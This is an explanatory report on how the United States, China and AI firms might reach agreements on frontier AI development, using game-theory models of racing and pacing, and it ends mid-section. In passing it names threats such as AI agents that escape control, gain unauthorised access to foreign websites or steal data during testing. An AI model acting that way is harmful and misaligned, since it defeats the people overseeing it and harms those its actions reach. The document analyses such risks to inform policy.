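# How states and firms with divergent interests reach international agreements on frontier AI

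## Who has to agree, on what, and what has been agreed so far?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and since about 2023 governments have discussed whether to adopt common rules for them. Such rules could cover how states warn each other of accidents, how developers test systems before release, or how fast development may go. As of early December 2026, no treaty between the United States and China limits the development of these systems, but the two governments have agreed to hold regular talks and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. A wider group of states has negotiated a human-rights convention on AI, and the United Nations has created two bodies.

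Here, a party is any state or firm whose consent or compliance an agreement needs. Firms count because a government can sign a promise about training (the long computation that produces a model from data), but the developer has to keep it. Racing means developing AI at full speed, and pacing means developing it only as fast as safety work advances.

### The parties and their aims

The United States hosts most of the leading developers, and its government wants to stay ahead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump considers beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. American officials fear theft. A White House memo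 accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Officials also fear dangers that a lead over China would not remove. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks with Beijing, said the two sides might discuss autonomous agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

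China wants chips and a say in writing the rules. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing would give the United Nations the central role. Its most immediate fear is that the United States will tighten export controls. China "needs to stop this spiral", an economist told Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China also guards its own secrets, and Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, argues that it cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

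Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Google make most of the decisions that an agreement would try to govern. Chatham House points out that they have commercial reasons to resist transparency duties, capability limits and verification, because their market rewards secrecy and speed. Several of their leaders have nevertheless called for a slower pace. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in China, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have publicly supported safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what a firm would accept if a rule cost it money.

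Chip suppliers matter because AI training needs their chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips and has an interest in selling them, relies on TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture them. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang favoured sales to China, as does Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Bessent takes a harder line. The American side therefore has no settled view on its strongest source of leverage. Trump himself argued against a total ban, saying that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves."

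Most other states build no frontier systems and want access to the technology. Chatham House finds that many developing countries put computing power, data and infrastructure ahead of regulation, and that middle powers no longer want strict rules because they worry about being cut off. The European Union has a binding AI Act but has moved towards "competitiveness" because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, India's task at the G20 is to go along with Washington's pro-market programme without dropping the demands of emerging economies.

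Chatham House concludes from this that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by international agreement, because it can regulate at home. That is right about harms that American systems cause, but not about the dangers on Bessent's list. American law does not bind a developer in Hangzhou, and an AI agent that escapes there can reach a hospital in Ohio. The United States needs something from China to address those dangers, so they are the starting point for possible agreements.

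### Five kinds of agreement

The table puts the main proposals in order of how much they ask.

| Agreement | What a party has to do | What it costs the party |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Tell the other side when an AI system causes serious harm, or nearly does | It admits failures and may reveal what its systems can do |
| Shared testing practice | Exchange methods for testing models | Some know-how passes to a rival |
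| Binding safety standards | Make developers meet common rules, with penalties | Slower releases and less freedom to set its own rules |
| Limits on training | Cap the computing power or the capability of new systems | Part of its lead, or of its chance to catch up |
| A pause | Stop developing more capable systems for a time | All the gains from new systems in the meantime |

Even notification requires domestic rules as well as an international agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system that obliges its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and staff the line with technical people. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings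 Institution suggests a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a fuller arrangement with four functions: shared definitions, routine exchange of information, notification procedures, and joint review after an incident. Joint review is the most demanding of these because it requires explaining to a rival how one's own system failed.

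MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue for a modest exchange of technical practice on testing, without negotiating a treaty. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models from the discussions. This would let both sides take part without conceding anything in their rivalry, but it would also leave each free to ignore what it learns.

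Starting with binding standards, an agreement requires each party to give up something it would otherwise do, and a party loses if the other side cheats. Whether that loss is enough to prevent an agreement depends on how the parties value the possible outcomes, which game theory can set out compactly.

### Three games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, where no party can gain by changing only its own. In the tables below, two parties, A and B, each choose to pace or to race. A's payoff comes first in every cell, and the payoffs are invented for illustration.

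The prisoner's dilemma is the most pessimistic of the three games.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives them 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. A promise to pace doesn't change this on its own, because each party still gains by breaking it. An agreement has to change the payoffs, and with these numbers a penalty of more than 2 for racing would be enough. A would then get less than 3 by racing if B paces, and less than −1 by racing if B races, so pacing would be better in both cases.

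With no authority above them, the parties can sometimes impose the penalty themselves, if they expect to meet again. In a repeated game, the parties play the same game round after round, and each can react to what the other did before. Suppose that each paces until the other races, and from then on races for good. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a party gives to the next round compared with the present one. Pacing for ever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Racing now brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Pacing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which means *d* must be at least one half. At *d* = 0.8, pacing is worth 15 and racing 9. At *d* = 0.4, pacing is worth 5 and racing about 5.7, so cooperation breaks down.

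Frontier AI can lower *d*. Chatham House describes the prize as a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. A government that believes this expects one decisive round and little after it, so its *d* is low and the threat of later retaliation does not deter it.

The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag together, but each can also leave and catch a hare alone.

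| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to pace if B paces (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0). There are two equilibria, both pacing and both racing, and both sides prefer the first. The obstacle is doubt about what the other side will do. If A thinks that B will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A paces only if *p* is at least two thirds. An agreement in this game needs no penalties, only enough assurance for each side that the other will pace, which even talks and visits can sometimes provide.

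In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both racing is now the worst outcome for both parties, as it would be if two hurried programmes caused a disaster that harmed both countries. In the two stable outcomes, one party races and the other gives way, and each wants to be the one that races. If they cannot settle who races, they may end up in a third equilibrium, where each races half the time. Both then race in a quarter of cases, and each averages 2. An agreement has to settle who gives way and what that party gets in return. Even a coin toss that both respect would raise the average to 2.5. Getting 3 each, by having neither race, would again take enforcement, because either party could gain 1 by racing.

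Changing a single payoff can turn one of these games into another. If the payoff for racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 5 to 2, because a hurried system might well harm its own builder, the game becomes a stag hunt. If that payoff stays at 5 but the payoff when both race falls from 1 to −1, the game becomes chicken. Much of the disagreement over whether a deal on AI is possible is about these two payoffs, which nobody has measured.

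Agreements among more than two parties face a further problem, because a lower risk of an AI catastrophe is a public good. It benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it, and one party's benefit takes nothing away from another's. If the United States and China paced AI development, for example, Brazil and Kenya would be safer even if they had signed nothing and contributed nothing. Suppose that each of ten states can spend $3 million on safety work that is worth $1 million to every state. Each contribution creates $10 million of benefit in total but returns only $1 million to the state that made it. In this ten-player prisoner's dilemma, no state contributes, although each would be $7 million better off if all did.

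### The record to December 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, China-US Focus (2024) reported. Later that year, the two governments agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years, according to aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

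The most concrete result so far came from President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The two governments published separate texts, both of which provide for a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The texts differ on the dialogue's name and the timing of its next exchange. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), uses "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "by November 2026". The Chinese list of outcomes, printed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026".

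The difference in names is smaller than it looks, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The American text therefore does not confine the channel to some future class of machine. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, the Indian business daily. It matters more that the White House did not define an incident, as Stan observes, and that the Chinese list contains no definition either. Until the two sides agree on a threshold, either can decide that a given accident does not qualify.

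China and the United States also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, called it an "important pathway" and in the same answer asked for a central UN role. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both governments could accept the September outcome because it leaves that question open. On the scale of demands, the outcome counts as incident notification. It has been agreed in principle, but the practical arrangements that Triolo lists are not yet in place.

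In a speech before the next summit, Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. According to Mint's summary, he set out four aims for the talks in Shenzhen: to prevent misunderstandings, to share best practices for testing advanced models, to keep human judgment in control, and to establish a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Sharing testing practices would take the dialogue a step further. The alert line was still on the list in November, which suggests that the channel from September was not yet working.

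Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Neither government seems to have published the results of any formal session the new dialogue held around the summit.

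A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA noted that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and Bessent's descriptions of it differ in scope. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him speaking first of humans being involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then of "major military actions", and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human. The broadest version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the narrowest covers little more than the decision to start a war, which no government is known to want to hand to a machine. Because the promise is unwritten and has three possible meanings, a breach would be hard to prove and neither side can easily rely on it. It also falls outside the scale, since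 it restricts how armies use AI but not how AI is developed.

On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ, which carried the report from the American network NPR, found no detail on what the guardrails would contain or when they would be negotiated. For now this is a statement of intent that nobody can place on the scale.

The next occasion is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. The summit had not yet taken place when Reuters published *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) on 4 December. Expectations for AI should be low, because a White House official said in September that Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

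Outside the US-China track, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it, but China did not. The convention binds the states that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and sets no technical standard for frontier models, so it is not a binding safety standard of the kind in the table. In 2025 the UN set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states and others meet. Neither body can compel anyone to act. Chatham House adds that because the UN usually decides by consensus, its texts tend towards the least that all members will accept.

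The United States and China have agreed on nothing higher up the scale. The only measures there are the European Union's own law, a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, and proposals such as a draft treaty against premature superintelligence. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September result may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

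The United States restricts China's AI training without China's consent. It does not let China buy any Nvidia chip more advanced than the H200, and Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders even for that chip, as China tries to build its own supply. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

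## When does a self-interested developer prefer restraint to racing?

The three games above used invented payoffs, and a change in one number was enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Since 2013 researchers have built models that derive the payoffs from assumptions about how a developer gets ahead, what a lead is worth and how likely a disaster is. The parties in these models care only about their own results, so they hold back only when they expect to do better by it than by racing.

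### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

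No team in this model can slow down or drop out. Each decides only how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. When no team knows any capability, not even its own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and those wins are now riskier. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that value is above 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. Extra teams raise the danger because each team wins less often, so its own low safety is less often what harms it.

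Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how capable they and their rivals are raises the danger because it gives teams reasons to take risks. A team that learns it is weak cuts back on safety to compensate, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead.

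Both results have exceptions. If capability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. At μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. When μ and *e* are both low, full information can be safer than partial information. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67% if the teams know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

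The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, so luck in research plays no part. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. The states trade safety for performance in the same way, but a lead only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on the decisiveness of the race, *m*. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly raises the chance of winning.

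Decisiveness also determines whether openness is dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they find they are close. The second effect is stronger when decisiveness and enmity are both high, as Armstrong and colleagues had found. When decisiveness is lower, the first effect is stronger, and public information is safer than private. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch occurs at *m* = 6. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Successive frontier models look like such iterations, which would put AI towards the end of the range where openness is dangerous.

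The historical examples fit the model loosely. The United States built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. After the launch of Sputnik showed publicly how close the two space programmes were, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases are good evidence that governments speed up, but weaker evidence that they give up safety to do so. The atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing their results. Once the uncertainty had narrowed, the United States spent heavily on the project and carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

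### Two firms that can change speed

In both models the parties choose once, but real developers watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that do this. The paper appeared in September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to pace frontier development and leaders of several rival firms voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when firms that care only about profit would pace development without a government making them.

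At every moment, each of two firms picks a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes, which may grow with the gap between the frontier and the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause when the frontier is above the threshold, their existing models remain dangerous until safety work catches up.

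Before any disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* here means the firm's own capability and *B* its rival's. α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must exceed α − β, because otherwise endless growth would make the present value of their profits infinite.

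Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. Under racing, a firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, two firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are above it, they pause until safety work catches up, unless the wait would be so long that they would do better by racing. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while a firm that is ahead does what is best for itself, which may be to wait for the follower or to keep racing.

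The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Let two firms start level on the threshold, each with a profit of 1. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β), and each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). If they race, their profits grow at the full rate α − β, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so each firm is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is at least as good when

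λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. Take α = 0.4, β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, all per year. The cutoff hazard is then 0.10, or a nearly 10% chance of disaster each year. Pacing is worth 5 to each firm. Racing is worth 6.67 if the hazard is 0.05, but only 4 if it is 0.15.

Below the cutoff, no arrangement for permanent pacing can last, because a firm that always races gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does. It sets the frontier alone, so the hazard is the same as if both firms raced, and its profit is higher if the rival is slower. When racing is worth 6.67 and pacing 5, for example, either firm would abandon the arrangement.

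Above the cutoff, both firms are better off if both pace, but they may still race. If a leading firm at the threshold has a rival that races no matter what, the leader avoids a hazard of λ for each year it slows to speed *g*. It also ends that year with 1 − *g* less capability than if it had raced, which lowers the logarithm of its profit by (1 − *g*)α at every later date. It recovers part of this loss, through β, only if the rival slows too and is therefore weaker. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.20 with these numbers. At a hazard of 0.15, each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing but still does best to race if it expects the other to race.

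| Hazard per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.25 | 2.86 | 5 | Only pacing |

At each of the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The middle range of hazards, in which two firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants, exists because the firms compete for customers. Its width is (1 − *g*)β, so it is wider when one firm's progress takes more from the other. If β were close to zero, each firm would hold back almost as soon as joint restraint was worthwhile.

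A slight gain can be enough to keep developers racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a rising hazard, a leader on the threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it paces until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races at once. It therefore races for a gain of less than 2%.

In the last row of the table, "only pacing" refers to a choice between these two strategies. The case against racing also depends on one firm being ahead, since only the leader can lower the danger by slowing down alone. If two firms are exactly level and one races, the other cannot make anyone safer by holding back.

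### What makes pacing easier or harder

Pacing is harder if the firms start from a dangerous position. Suppose they are level but already above the threshold. During a pause, their profits stop growing, and the danger lasts until safety work catches up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, a pause is better than racing only if safety work can catch up within about one year, or within about 2.3 years if the hazard is 0.30. Firms that put off restraint until their systems are well ahead of safety work may no longer want it, even if they would have chosen it earlier.

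Faster safety work favors restraint because firms give up less by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04. At a hazard of 0.05, pacing is then worth 7.14 against 6.67 for racing, so firms that would have raced can now agree to pace. Patience also favors restraint when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst dangers of a race come late. Firms in the model cannot change the speed of safety work. A real firm can spend money on it, but safety work is a public good, so each firm has some reason to leave it to others. When the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of risk even if safety work moves almost as fast as development.

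Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening, as in the repeated game earlier, to race forever once the other departs from the plan. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this works if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, so neither firm would want to go back on it. Unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the other firm responds immediately, so a firm that cheats doesn't get a round of extra profit first.

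Cooperation between firms need not be safe, though. When α is larger than *r* + λ, two firms in the middle region can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, if they use strategies that depend on past behaviour. The public would gain nothing from this arrangement. The firms' interests also diverge from the public's at low hazards. At 0.05 a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 39%, yet both firms prefer to race. Since each gets the outcome it wants, they are not in a dilemma, and help with coordination would change nothing.

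This happens because a firm counts only the loss of its own future profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the harm to society into account. They also think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A government that values its citizens' lives should then want to pace at lower hazards than a company does, unless it also sees much more to gain from being ahead. Low private stakes are a reason for regulation at home, where a government can make a developer pay for the risk it imposes on others. International bargaining starts from each government's own stakes.

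### When the rival cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In practice, a company may work with a model for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay *L* between building a model and deploying it. Only deployment reveals the model to the rival, brings in profit and creates risk.

A firm that is supposed to pace can now race in secret for the length of the delay. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival cannot close because nobody can develop faster than full speed. The firm profits from that lead until a disaster occurs. With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers as before, secret racing is worth 4.37 when the delay is one year, 4.69 when it is two and 5.20 when it is four. Pacing is still worth 5, so it remains the better choice for delays of up to about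 3.1 years. If the hazard is 0.11, only just above the cutoff, secret racing becomes the better choice once the delay is longer than about six months.

At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because a secret lead is not worth the danger. Below the lower cutoff, no delay is short enough for pacing to survive. Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so even complete openness would make pacing possible but not guaranteed. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, but regardless of those inputs, parties can tolerate the least secrecy when pacing is only slightly better for them than racing.

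Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. The section on verification covers what such an evaluator would need to see. Their model probably understates what is at stake, because it treats a system as harmless until deployment. It leaves out the possibility that a system escapes from the laboratory or steals data while its developer is testing it. Yet even two firms that keep to the pace have internal models that are ahead of the safety threshold by *gL*.

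This result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models deal with different information. In the older model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, then make a single choice and cannot respond to what their rivals do. In the newer one, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the agreed speed and can respond. An agreement could therefore gain the benefit of information without the danger if it let each side confirm the other's pace without revealing how close the contest is. That may be hard to arrange, because a rival's speed over several years is also evidence of its position.

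### Dilemma or coordination problem?

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two game-theory models of the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less weight on safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *F* and the other receives *S*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

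A country that accelerates against a slower rival improves its odds by 0.5 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game structured like the stag hunt. Let *F* = 10, *S* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which makes the gain 2. The table shows what one country gets.

| Own choice | *c* = 1, rival at baseline | *c* = 1, rival accelerates | *c* = 3, rival at baseline | *c* = 3, rival accelerates |
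|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, a country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back or accelerates. With a cost of 3, it does best to copy its rival, so there are two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both accelerate.

In this model, the countries can still end up racing however large the loss *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer *c* whatever the other does, so the size of *c* does not affect the other's decision, and accelerating still gives it better odds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) generalizes this point with a more pessimistic model, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be if the winner's advantage is large enough.

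That conclusion is too strong for a country that thinks its rival might hold back. In the example above, a country should stay at the baseline if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least 2/*c*. It needs to be two-thirds sure at a cost of 3, but only one-fifth sure at a cost of 10. Greater danger does not rule out a race, but both sides need less trust to avoid one.

The cost also drops out only because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates the whole risk and a second adds nothing. They list this among the assumptions that future work could change. If the first country to accelerate instead created one cost and the second added another, each cost would have to be compared with the gain from accelerating, which would still be 2.

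| Cost created by the first to accelerate | Cost added by the second | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Below 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 2 | Below 2 | Coordination game |
| Below 2 | Above 2 | Chicken |
| Above 2 | Above 2 | Holding back is best whatever the rival does |

A country's choice therefore depends on how much danger it would add by racing, given what its rival is doing. If the danger comes from the single most advanced system in the world, a second racer adds little, and the countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. If it comes from every careless project separately, through thefts, leaks and accidents, the second racer may add as much as the first. Abraham and colleagues consider a game of chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they treat the danger as fixed. Chicken becomes quite possible if two hurried programmes are more dangerous than one.

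Others think the dilemma rests on an inflated view of the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, they argue, a race also raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the systems and the undermining of liberal democracy. In RAND's terms, a larger *F* − *S* brings a larger *c*. This link is plausible, especially for war, since a rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack first. But it doesn't settle which game the countries are in, because if the prize and the cost both double, the larger one is still larger. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds only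 if the cost grows faster than the prize or is higher from the start.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the assumptions behind the case for racing imply a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes those assumptions. It argues that racing may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think and makes an opponent more likely to race. The second argument matters most in a coordination game, where a government that visibly speeds up gives the other side a reason to expect a race and join it.

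The other RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), models the United States and China as able to attack each other's progress. In the simplest version, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that might come out of an AGI breakthrough, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out sabotage, so a firm that slows down loses profit but is never attacked. Their result is therefore safer to apply to two companies under one legal system than to two nuclear powers.

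Repetition makes matters worse for Root, although it is the classic remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. The repeated version of the game by Abraham and colleagues suggests a reason. The arrival of AGI ends the game, which weakens the threat of later retaliation, as a single decisive round did earlier. Suppose a country gains 1 by accelerating alone, as in the dilemma above, and each round passes without AGI with probability *q*. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, holding back is stable only if it brings better returns in the meantime, for instance from products that customers trust more. This advantage must exceed (1 − *q*)/*q* per round, which is 0.11 at *q* = 0.9 and 1 at *q* = 0.5. Two governments can therefore support restraint with modest benefits while they believe AGI is many rounds away, but they need much larger benefits once they think the next round may be the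 last.

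## If a better deal exists for everyone, why might the parties fail to reach it?

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may race even when both would do better by pacing. Governments can negotiate before they choose, but that doesn't always lead them to the better result. Bargaining theory studies when a deal is possible, how the parties would divide the gain, and why they sometimes fail to agree.

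A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to its outside option. Suppose A leads B in AI, and they can share 10 units of benefit if they agree on rules. Without rules, they race, which is worth 4 units to A and 2 to B. Any division that gives A more than 4 and less than 8 is in the range. If racing were worth 7 to A and 4 to B, they would need more than 11 units to satisfy both, and no range would exist.

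Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that states on the brink of war nearly always have a bargaining range, because war destroys something they could have shared. In his example, two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

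Racing to build AI is different, because it also creates valuable systems. When hazards were low, both firms in the model preferred racing, and pacing produced no gain for them to share. A bargaining range exists for AI only if the danger and waste of a race outweigh the benefits of speed. The question is why the parties might fail to agree even then.

### How would they divide the gain?

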